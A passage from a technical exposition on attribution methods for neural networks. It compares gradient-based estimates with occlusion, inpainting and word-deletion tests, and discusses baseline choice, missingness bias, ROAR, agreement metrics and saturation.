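An inpainting model is a network trained to fill a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Using it as the baseline answers a more natural question about how much the score depends on what is in the region, compared with what one would expect there from the rest of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen's model needed about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. At that speed, filling 4,356 positions takes nearly 15 minutes, plus the time to run the classifier.

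Grey squares 53 pixels wide lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.09 even when they lay entirely outside the box around the object. Inpainted squares of the same size lowered it by 0.04. More than half of the background's apparent importance therefore came from the grey fill. Some of the remaining 0.04 may reflect real use of the background, which can be evidence for an object.

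The main weakness of inpainting is that it may restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, the inpainting model completed the car, and the probability fell substantially only when the whole car disappeared. The test can therefore show a small effect for a part that the network relied on heavily, because the altered image contains a new version of that part.

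Inpainting also works badly when the hole is larger than its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and used an inpainting model to fill in the background. The model added feathers and beaks to it. Filling in a covered object from the surrounding scene is much closer to what such a model learned to do.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

A single filling is one guess about what might have been there. Another approach averages the score over many plausible fillings, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the image:

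removal effect = score on the original − Σ (probability of each filling × score with that filling)

Suppose the original score is 0.9 and a region has three plausible fillings. The most likely, with a probability of 0.5, leaves the score at 0.9. The others, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, give scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted average is 0.77, so the removal effect is 0.13. An inpainting model that always produced the most likely filling would give an effect of zero.

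Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to image patches under the name prediction difference analysis. It estimates what the network would predict if the contents of the region were unknown. Of all the replacements here, it best represents "absent", but it is also the slowest. According to Ancona and colleagues, the method can take hours for one image and improves only slightly on a fixed baseline. They thought it suitable only for images, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) lists later versions, including one for text. The quality of the average depends on the model that supplies the fillings. If that model nearly always redraws the missing part, averaging has the same fault as inpainting.

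### Removing words

Words are easy to delete from text, and deleting one shows what the model would predict for the shorter text, which is sometimes what we want to know. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "good" leaves an incomplete sentence, and the score may then change because of the grammar.

Deletion also moves every later word to a new position and can change how the software divides the text into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by leaving the token in place and blocking attention to it, so that other tokens can't receive information from it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations of the deletion test substitute a placeholder to keep the length stable.

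Recent studies use different placeholders. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces the tokens of a question with the padding token, which normally fills unused positions. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. Sridhar and colleagues replace words with the invented string "UNKWORDS". *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from text, masks the highest-ranked tokens and measures the fall in the predicted probability of dementia. All of these require one model run per altered text, so the choice among them depends on how the model learned to treat the placeholder.

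A mask token is a good choice for a model trained to guess masked words, because its normal input includes masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires this kind of match, counting a removal test as valid only if training covered the altered inputs the test uses. By that standard, padding in the middle of a question is doubtful unless the model learned to ignore it there, and "UNKWORDS" is a strange word that may carry its own meaning.

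*Noiser* (2025) argues that even a small change to a word or its embedding can take a text outside the range of normal input. It proposes adding noise to embeddings, small enough that the prediction stays the same. This avoids strange inputs, but it measures how robust the prediction is to small changes, which is closer to what a gradient measures than to the effect of removing a word.

### When the score falls because the input looks strange

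Covering part of an image with a grey square makes the input off-distribution, because the network was trained on photographs without such squares. The score may then fall because the image looks strange, even if the covered part was unimportant. This is the most common objection to removal tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the problem can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. The accuracy of a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. The same kind of network trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use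 it.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the mean colour, and train new networks on the result. If the ranking is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. The plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

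Jain and colleagues studied how the strangeness of images with parts removed affects individual predictions. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs, in random order and in order of importance, and compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token, so it can run on only some of them. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

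As black squares covered more of the image, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class. The transformer usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They found it with the mean colour and random colours as well as black, and with every size of square they tried, although very large squares reduced it. Blur also reduced it, but left evidence in the image.

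This bias can make an explanation unreliable. LIME, a popular attribution method, masks many random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's weights give the importance of each region. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours. The most important regions under one colour matched those under another barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar pattern in 100,000 images with many regions greyed out, where about a fifth of the predictions fell into three classes, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze".

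These results concern images with many regions missing at once. In ordinary occlusion, one square of 29 by 29 pixels covers only 1.7% of a photograph, so the distortion is likely to be much smaller. The difference between 0.09 and 0.04 for background squares shows that some distortion remains, and that difference is large enough to matter when the effects being measured are small.

Using a transformer is not enough to avoid the bias, because a good part of its advantage comes from how regions are removed. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for their transformer instead of dropping tokens, the distortion was smaller than for ResNet-50 but larger than with dropped tokens. Sridhar and colleagues found that a transformer trained to detect brain tumours changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts of a scan, although the tumour was still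 visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are removed.

### What retraining and correction change

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining reveals more about the dataset's key features than about the original network.

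Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial data. Each example has 16 features. Four contain a weak signal plus noise, and the other twelve contain only noise. Most of the noise comes from a single source that affects all 16 features. Hooker and colleagues ranked the twelve noise features as the most important, which is the worst possible ranking, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all twelve noise features (75% of the total) were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

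Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, since the ranking was wrong about which features carried the signal. But the original linear model does use the noise features. The best linear fit gives them weights that cancel the shared noise in the four informative features, so removing them damages that model, and the test without retraining detects the damage. A retrained model can cancel the noise by combining those four features. ROAR therefore identifies features that contain information about the label, whereas someone computing a gradient wants to know which features this network uses.

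The same reasoning applies to the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% on ImageNet. Part of the gap arises because the altered images were unfamiliar to the old network, and part because the new networks learned to use sparse pixels in ways the old one had not.

Song and colleagues raise a separate problem with ROAR. They found that blurring attribution maps before using them to rank pixels lowered the accuracy of the retrained networks, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. Blurred maps remove pixels in compact blocks, which does much more damage than removing scattered pixels, as the bird experiment shows. The two winning methods in the original ROAR study tended to remove whole objects, so this may also explain some of their success.

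Retraining is a better answer for a developer who has not yet settled on a network. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, and black squares then disturbed its predictions much less. The removal test applies to the network in use only if the developer deploys this retrained one, so retraining does not help explain a network already in service.

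Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and doesn't change the network. They multiply the network's logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the original prediction on the unaltered one. The method needs only the network's outputs, and it works best with a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed.

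This correction has two weaknesses for measuring removal effects. First, some of the altered scans no longer contain the tumour, so the prediction should change, but the correction still pushes the prediction toward the original answer. Second, if the original and altered inputs receive different corrections, the difference between their scores mixes the effect of removal with the difference between the corrections. Using the same correction for both avoids the second problem, provided the gradient is also computed from the corrected score.

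An ordinary removal effect is still real. If a grey square lowers the score by 0.3, the network does respond that way, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing the covered part and how much from adding a grey square. The gradient is computed on the original photograph, so a strong reaction to the strangeness of the square can also make the first-order estimate inaccurate.

### How the baseline changes the estimate

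The first-order estimate depends on the baseline through the displacement. For one pixel with a value of 0.4 and a partial derivative of 2, the table gives the estimate for three baselines, along with the removal effect for two scores that both have a slope of 2 at 0.4.

| Baseline | Displacement | First-order estimate | Removal effect if S = 2x | Removal effect if S = 6x − 5x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
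| 0 (black) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 (grey) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 1 (white) | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

For the linear score, changing the baseline from black to grey reverses the sign of both the estimate and the removal effect. Both results are correct, because the pixel raises the class score compared with black and lowers it compared with grey. If the estimate used black and the removal test used grey, they would disagree only because their baselines differed.

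For the curved score, the estimate is close to the true effect with the grey baseline, which is only 0.1 away. It is half the true effect with black and has the wrong sign with white. A nearby baseline tends to make the gradient look reliable, partly because it removes little.

Gradients and removal also differ when we average over replacements. The first-order estimate is linear in the displacement, so averaging it over several replacements gives the same result as using their average as the baseline. The removal effect can differ considerably between the two. If black and white are equally likely, the average first-order estimate is (0.8 − 1.2)/2 = −0.2, the same as for a grey baseline. For the curved score, the average removal effect is (1.6 + 0.6)/2 = 1.1, whereas replacing the pixel with grey gives −0.15.

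Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue for keeping the sign of attributions, which people often discard by taking absolute values. In their example, a model uses the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to tell healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease. A doctor would want to know whether a larger volume counts towards health or disease. They propose choosing a baseline on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally, and they tested this on synthetic data with integrated gradients.

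A baseline that leaves the network undecided between two classes makes the attributions explain why the network prefers one class to the other. But such a baseline can still contain the feature in question. For hippocampal volume, the average among healthy people of the same age would be an easier baseline to interpret, while zero would not describe any living patient.

Some removals have no baseline value. Deleting a word, dropping an image token or blocking attention takes the feature out without moving it to another value, so there is no displacement to multiply the gradient by. Jain and colleagues tried a method that learns a mask by following gradients, but they could not combine it with dropped tokens because a token is either present or gone. To compare a gradient with a removal test on text, one can replace the word with a mask token. The displacement is then the word's embedding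 minus the mask token's embedding.

### Choosing a replacement and checking it

A workable rule is to choose the replacement closest to what would be there without the feature, then check that it differs from the original content and resembles the model's training data. To test whether a network used a dog or the lawn behind it, the region should follow the dog's outline, and inpainting is a good replacement because lawn would be there without the dog. Inpainting is risky for testing whether the network used the dog's ear, since the inpainting model will probably draw another ear. A plain colour that contrasts with the fur is safer. For a language model trained with masks, the mask token is the natural choice. For a vision transformer, dropping tokens is the best option if the result doesn't have to be predicted from a gradient.

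The tester should then repeat both the removal test and the first-order estimate with a second baseline that has a different weakness. Black and white are a useful pair because no pixel can match both. Grey and inpainting are another good pair, since grey looks strange and inpainting can restore the removed evidence. If the effect has the same sign and a similar size under both baselines, it probably does not depend on the choice of baseline.

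Replacing a region with grey sometimes has a large effect when inpainting it has a small one, and looking at the inpainted image often explains the difference. If the inpainting drew a new ear, the small effect is uninformative because the ear was replaced rather than removed. If it drew only plausible background, the grey square itself may have caused much of the drop, and placing the same square on an empty part of the photograph gives a rough idea of how much. If the two results still differ, they measure different things and should both be reported.

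## How closely gradient and removal results agree in practice

A first-order estimate and a removal effect have the same units when they use the same score, region and baseline, so computing both for many regions shows how closely they match. They match well in small networks that behave almost linearly and tend to match less closely in larger ones. However, published studies compare different quantities: some use raw gradients, some multiply the gradient by the displacement, and several replace plain occlusion with other methods that perturb the input.

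### Setting up a fair comparison

The gradient and removal maps should explain the same score, preferably a logit, and use the same baseline. The tester should sum the products of gradient and displacement over exactly the regions that the removal test overwrites, and keep the signs in both maps. Otherwise a mismatch may reflect only a difference in resolution or a lost minus sign.

The result also needs a chance level, the agreement that two unrelated maps would reach. For a correlation this is zero in theory, but the object in a photograph is often near the centre, so the maps of two different photographs may have their largest values in similar places. Comparing the gradient map of one photograph with the occlusion map of another gives a more realistic chance level.

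Measures that count the features two explanations share can score far above zero by chance. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-one named different top features, 19 opposite signs, and 18 a different order among the top features. The researchers turned these answers into six measures and applied them to several datasets. They compared the top 5 of the 7 features that describe criminal defendants in COMPAS, and the top 11 words in sentences from AG News, a set of news articles whose sentences average about 44 words.

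The table gives the value that each measure would have on average if both explanations ranked the features and chose the signs at random.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance level, COMPAS | Chance level, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both explanations include | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if the signs also match | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top features in the same position in both | 0.14 | 0.02 |
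| Signed rank agreement | The same, if the signs also match | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Correlation between the two rankings | 0 | 0 |

A feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance on COMPAS but a strong result on AG News. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Krishna and colleagues also found lower rank agreement on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggested that the larger number of features might be one reason. This is plausible because the chance level for rank agreement falls from 0.14 with 7 features to 0.05 with 20.

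### Why the measures give different verdicts

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one map's values are plotted against the other's. Spearman correlation does the same with the ranks. Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs that the two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the same order. Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, compares only the first k features in each map.

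Suppose that a model classifies the sentence "the film is superb and moving" as positive, with these results:

| Word | Removal effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| moving | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.998 and the top two words are the same. The Spearman correlation is only 0.43 and the Kendall correlation only 0.20, because the four unimportant words are in reverse order. Most people would call this a good prediction, but the two rank correlations give the order of "is" and "and" as much weight as the order of "superb" and "film".

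A high Pearson correlation can overstate agreement, because one region with a very large effect may produce nearly all of the correlation even if the estimates for the other regions are worthless.

None of these four measures detects an error of scale, so halving every estimate in the table would leave them all unchanged. Deng and colleagues' prediction for 4-by-4 patches in a convolutional network was off by about 60%, and a correlation could hide an error that large. The cosine similarity between the two maps (a correlation that does not subtract the averages first) would still be at least 0.8. A tester who wants to predict removal effects, and not only rank them, should therefore report the size of the error alongside any correlation.

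In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used six explanation methods to draw heatmaps for a small transformer's classification of one sentence from a film review. Nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall correlation between them was 0.01. Over the full datasets, however, Spearman and Pearson correlations gave results similar to Kendall's, so the choice of coefficient does not explain the low averages in the paper.

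Rank agreement is stricter still. If one explanation orders five features A, B, C, D, E and another orders them E, A, B, C, D, they share every feature but none is in the same position, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. On AG News, Krishna and colleagues found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they described as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. Yet on the same data, the raw gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

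### The Sensitivity-n test

Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of every set of n features to add up to the effect of removing that set. No method that Ancona and colleagues studied has this property for every n in a typical non-linear network, so they measured how close each one comes. They designed the test after their experiment on an image of a zero, in which integrated gradients overtook occlusion once about 20 pixels had been removed.

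For one input and one value of n, they picked n features at random, added up their attributions, set those features to zero and recorded the change in the score. They repeated this for 100 random sets and computed the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes. They then averaged the correlation over about a thousand inputs from each dataset, and repeated the procedure for values of n from one to about 80% of the features.

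The networks ranged from very simple to fairly large for 2017:

| Data | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four kinds of unit | 97.9% to 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | A convolutional network | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-style photographs | Inception V3, a large convolutional network | 95.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | A shallow fully connected network and an LSTM, which reads the words in order | 87.3% for both |

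The comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness. Every method used a baseline of zero and kept the signs of its attributions. Ancona and colleagues added up the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels and blanked the channels together, and they did the same with the numbers in a word's embedding. They left out raw gradient magnitudes, so their gradient results cover only methods that multiply by the displacement from the baseline.

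A correlation of 1 is a weaker result than satisfying Sensitivity-n. In the earlier example of x₁² + x₂², gradient × input fails Sensitivity-n, but its sums correlate perfectly with the true effects. The test measures how well a method identifies which removals have larger effects, not whether it predicts the size of those effects correctly.

The random sets also consist of scattered pixels, whereas an occlusion test usually covers a connected patch. Removing scattered pixels can leave most of the useful information in place, as the experiment with bird photographs showed. The correlations for 100 scattered pixels may therefore differ from those for a 10-by-10 patch.

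### Where the gradient tracked occlusion

Single-feature occlusion always has a correlation of 1 at n = 1, because its attributions are the removal effects. The correlation for gradient × input at n = 1 therefore measures how well the first-order estimate predicts single-feature occlusion.

As n grew, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily in every experiment, because adding up the separate effects of features misses their interactions. It stayed fairly high in the simple networks, even for medium-sized sets of pixels. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or a related method for the joint effect of many.

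Ancona and colleagues found that in some networks, gradient × input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods. One example was a fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, whose output levels off smoothly at both ends. They infer that, in this network, the slope at the input was very close to the average slope as a single pixel moves to its baseline. Integrated gradients use more information but can be further from the effect of removing one pixel, because all the pixels change together along their path.

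All the methods gave equivalent results on the shallow network that classified film reviews, and the correlation was at its maximum for nearly every n. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing to the output independently of its context.

The network's structure makes this near-perfect agreement believable. It has one hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, and each unit receives a weighted sum over a review of up to 500 words. Removing one word changes the sum only slightly, so few units switch on or off. Removing many random words tends to shrink the positive and negative parts of the sum in similar proportions, which would leave many units in the same state. The task also requires little context, since the shallow network was as accurate as the LSTM. Such close agreement would probably not hold for a task where one word's meaning depends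 heavily on another.

Results were much worse on Inception V3. All the gradient methods were poor at predicting the sign of an attribution, and their maps contained a lot of fine-grained noise. This is a serious failure for predicting removal, because an estimate with the wrong sign predicts a rise in the score where removal causes a fall. The error may come from the shape of the score between the input and the baseline. It does not come from omitting the displacement, since every method in the test included it.

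Signs were reliable in some cases. In the smaller networks, the correlations came close to 1 for at least some values of n. Ancona and colleagues take this as evidence that signed attributions can correctly identify features that count against a class. In their experiment on the image of a zero, removing such features raised the score, as predicted.

### Leaving out words

The removal test for text is often called leave-one-out because it deletes one word at a time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, computed leave-one-out effects and gradients on twelve text tasks, including film reviews, hospital records and questions about short stories. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and uses attention, weights that determine how much each word's representation contributes to the output.

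Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights can serve as explanations, so their main results compare attention with gradients and with leave-one-out effects. The average Kendall correlations with attention range from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. These figures do not measure how well a gradient predicts the effect of deleting a word, because two methods can each correlate weakly with attention and still agree closely with each other.

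They also correlated gradients directly with leave-one-out effects. They report that this correlation was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the one between attention and gradients. The exception was SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

These differences allow a rough estimate of how closely gradients and leave-one-out effects agree. Over the twelve tasks, the average correlation with attention is about 0.29 for leave-one-out and 0.32 for gradients. Adding the reported differences to these averages gives about 0.5 and 0.57 respectively. The average Kendall correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects was therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.6, which means that the two put 75% to 80% of word pairs in the same order.

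Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is closer to gradient × input. Their network represents each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary, and they differentiate the output with respect to that 1. Changing the 1 to 0 sets the word's embedding to zero. Because this change has size 1, multiplying the derivative by it changes nothing, so the derivative is already the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the embedding. Neely and colleagues describe it as input × gradient.

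Several details of the set-up could have lowered the agreement. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient, but deleting a word lets the network redistribute its attention. They deleted words, whereas the gradient estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero. They measured changes in the output probabilities, where the final sigmoid or softmax adds curvature. They also took absolute values of both measures, so their figures don't show how often the gradient matched the sign of an effect.

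They acknowledge that many irrelevant words may add noise to a Kendall correlation. They reply that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much as the correlations with attention, yet the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was clearly higher. This is a reasonable defence of their conclusion about attention. Such noise would also mean that 0.5 to 0.6 may understate how well the gradient identified the few words that mattered most.

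### LIME and KernelSHAP instead of occlusion

Later studies of text mostly compared gradients with LIME or KernelSHAP instead of leave-one-out. KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME whose weights estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, over all possible orders of removing the features one by one. Both methods depend on inputs with many features missing, so if features interact, gradients that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each feature alone would still disagree with them.

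Krishna and colleagues compared four gradient methods (raw gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients) with two perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP) on an LSTM trained on AG News. Spearman correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The gradient methods agreed better with one another than with either perturbation method. The two perturbation methods also disagreed with each other, so part of the gap between gradients and perturbation comes from the choice of perturbation.

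Neely and colleagues compared LIME with integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a compact version of the transformer BERT, and on a recurrent network like the one Jain and Wallace used. They trained each model three times for each of five tasks and explained 500 examples per trained model. The table gives the average Kendall correlations.

| Dataset | Task | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
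| IMDb | Is the review positive? | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive? | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Quora | Are two questions duplicates? | 0.21 | 0.14 |

For film reviews on IMDb, the two methods put more than 80% of word pairs in the same order in the recurrent network but only about 55% in DistilBERT, where chance is 50%. LIME used 1,000 masked samples per text for both models, so its sampling noise probably lowers all the figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

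Agreement in the recurrent network was also lower for the three tasks that involve pairs of texts. These tasks require the model to relate words in one text to words in the other, which makes interactions more likely. In DistilBERT, the type of task made little consistent difference.

The gradient methods also disagreed with one another in the transformer. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each unit with its average slope between the baseline and the input. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximated integrated gradients well and quickly in most of their networks, but warned that the approximation fails when a network multiplies activations together, as their LSTM did. On SST-2, Neely and colleagues found a correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients of 0.87 in their recurrent network and 0.05 in DistilBERT. This result fits the warning, since transformers multiply activations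 in every attention layer.

Both methods multiply by a displacement, so omitting it does not explain the low correlations for DistilBERT. But the comparison uses integrated gradients in place of the first-order estimate and LIME in place of occlusion. It shows that these two popular substitutes disagree in a small transformer, and does not measure how well the first-order estimate would have predicted the effect of removing a single word. DistilBERT is also much smaller than current language models, and neither its low correlations nor the higher ones of the recurrent networks can be assumed to hold for those models.

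Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging explanations by how well they correlate with each other, because there may be no single ideal explanation. They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition for the task. Their criticism is sound when neither method can serve as the standard, but it does not apply when the goal is to predict the effect of removal, because the measured effect is then the standard by definition. Human intuition would be a poor substitute, since a network may rely on words no person would consider important.

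### Raw gradients and gradients times displacement

Raw gradients and gradient × input differ greatly on tabular data, where each input is a row of named features, although many studies group them as "gradient-based methods". On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that raw gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair.

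The same pattern appeared in all the COMPAS models tested with gradient methods, including logistic regression. That model is linear apart from its final sigmoid, which does not change how the derivatives rank. Its disagreement therefore comes entirely from comparing weights with weights times values, as in the example of the two investments.

Han and colleagues included occlusion itself in a similar comparison. They explained 100 predictions of a network with three hidden layers that estimates life expectancy, and measured the L1 distance between explanations (the sum of absolute differences between attributions). Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient × input and integrated gradients formed one cluster, and raw gradients and SmoothGrad formed another. The pattern was similar with other networks, with a 24-feature dataset of home-loan applications, and with cosine distance.

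L1 distance is more useful than a correlation here because it increases when an estimate has the wrong size. Gradient × input was therefore close to occlusion in size as well as in ranking. However, the life expectancy networks were probably close to linear, which would make the two methods agree more closely.

The split was much weaker on AG News, where Krishna and colleagues found high rank correlations between all pairs of gradient methods. This is possibly because word embeddings differ less in overall size than features such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, so multiplying by the input changes the ranking less. Whether a raw gradient is a usable substitute therefore depends partly on how much the displacements vary between features.

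Krishna and colleagues did not compare gradient methods with perturbation methods on photographs, so their study doesn't show how closely the two agree there. They compared LIME with KernelSHAP on superpixels and found a rank correlation of 0.90. They compared the gradient methods with one another on single pixels, where the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. These two methods differ in whether they multiply by the displacement, and single pixels are also much noisier units than superpixels. Adding up the gradient attributions within each superpixel would have allowed a comparison between the gradient and perturbation methods.

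Other evidence on photographs comes from looking at maps. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves gradient maps. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the original image, since multiplying by a sharp photograph can make a map look sharper whatever the network does. A sharper map is therefore weak evidence of better agreement with removal.

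*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined raw gradients in an Inception network, summing them over the colour channels to get one value per pixel. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera, even when the gradients came from an ablated version of the image. In other photographs too, the gradients often missed the pixels relevant to the predicted label. The pixels outside the camera might still have mattered to the network, and covering them while recording the score would have tested that directly.

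In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) challenged the assumption that sensitivity and importance are the same. Their experiments indicate that gradients do not necessarily identify the features that a prediction depends on. This is weaker evidence against the first-order estimate, which also includes the displacement.

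## Finding out why the two disagree

When a first-order estimate and a removal effect differ in a fair comparison, the cause is how the score changes between the original input and the altered one. Plotting the score between these two inputs identifies many of the possible causes, and a few extra removal tests distinguish the rest.

### The path plot

We start with the region fully replaced and restore the original content in ten equal steps. At step t, each value in the region is b + t·d, where b is the baseline and d is the displacement, so t = 0 is the occluded input and t = 1 is the original. For each of the eleven inputs, we run the network forwards to get the score and backwards to get the score's slope along the path, which is the sum over the region of displacement times partial derivative. We then plot the score and the slope against t.

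The slope at t = 1 is the first-order estimate. The removal effect is the score at t = 1 minus the score at t = 0, which equals the average slope over the whole path. If the slope is constant, the estimate and the removal effect must agree, so a mismatch points to a mistake in the set-up, such as a different baseline for each or a missing minus sign. If the average of the eleven slopes is far from the removal effect, the slope is changing between the plotted points and the plot needs more of them.

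Running eleven forward and backward passes per region would be far too slow for thousands of patch positions, but it is quick for the few regions where the two maps disagree most.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) recommend a similar plot to anyone who uses integrated gradients. Their path changes the whole image at once, and they plot the overall size of the gradient instead of the slope along the path, which can behave very differently.

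### Saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the score f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the first-order estimate is 0, but the removal effect is 1. On the path plot, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 1. A slope near zero at the original input but large nearer the baseline indicates saturation.

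*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, measured how common this saturation is. They scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero up to normal and recorded an Inception network's probability for the top class. The probability levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause. They suggest that gradients flatten only after a network has learned the important features well, which would explain why an accurate network can be so saturated.

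They also ran a removal test on the photograph of a camera in which most of the large gradients lay outside the camera. Blacking out areas to the left of and above the camera raised the probability of "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the pixels with large gradients there had not been supporting the prediction. The map probably contributed to the false impression that they had, because it showed only the relative sizes of the gradients. At full brightness the gradients were nearly zero, but the largest of them still looked important on the map.

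Miglani and colleagues used logits and replaced the whole image with a baseline of zero. Averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the logit completed 90% of its rise within the first 28% of the path from the baseline to the photograph in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. The gradient stayed well above zero on the flat part of the path after that point. Miglani and colleagues split integrated gradients at the 90% point and compared the attributions from the two parts. By construction, the attributions from the flat part add up to only a tenth of the total change in the logit. But the vector of these attributions was 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the vector from the steep part, so large positive and negative attributions must have cancelled in the sum.

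The score can stay flat as all the pixels change together, even if the gradient is nonzero at individual pixels, because the pixels' contributions can cancel. The first-order estimate for a small region may then be large.

Taking the gradient of a probability rather than a logit adds to the flattening, as in the earlier sigmoid example. For the camera photograph, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by about 0.006. This helps explain why the gradients in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* nearly vanished at full brightness while those of Miglani and colleagues did not.

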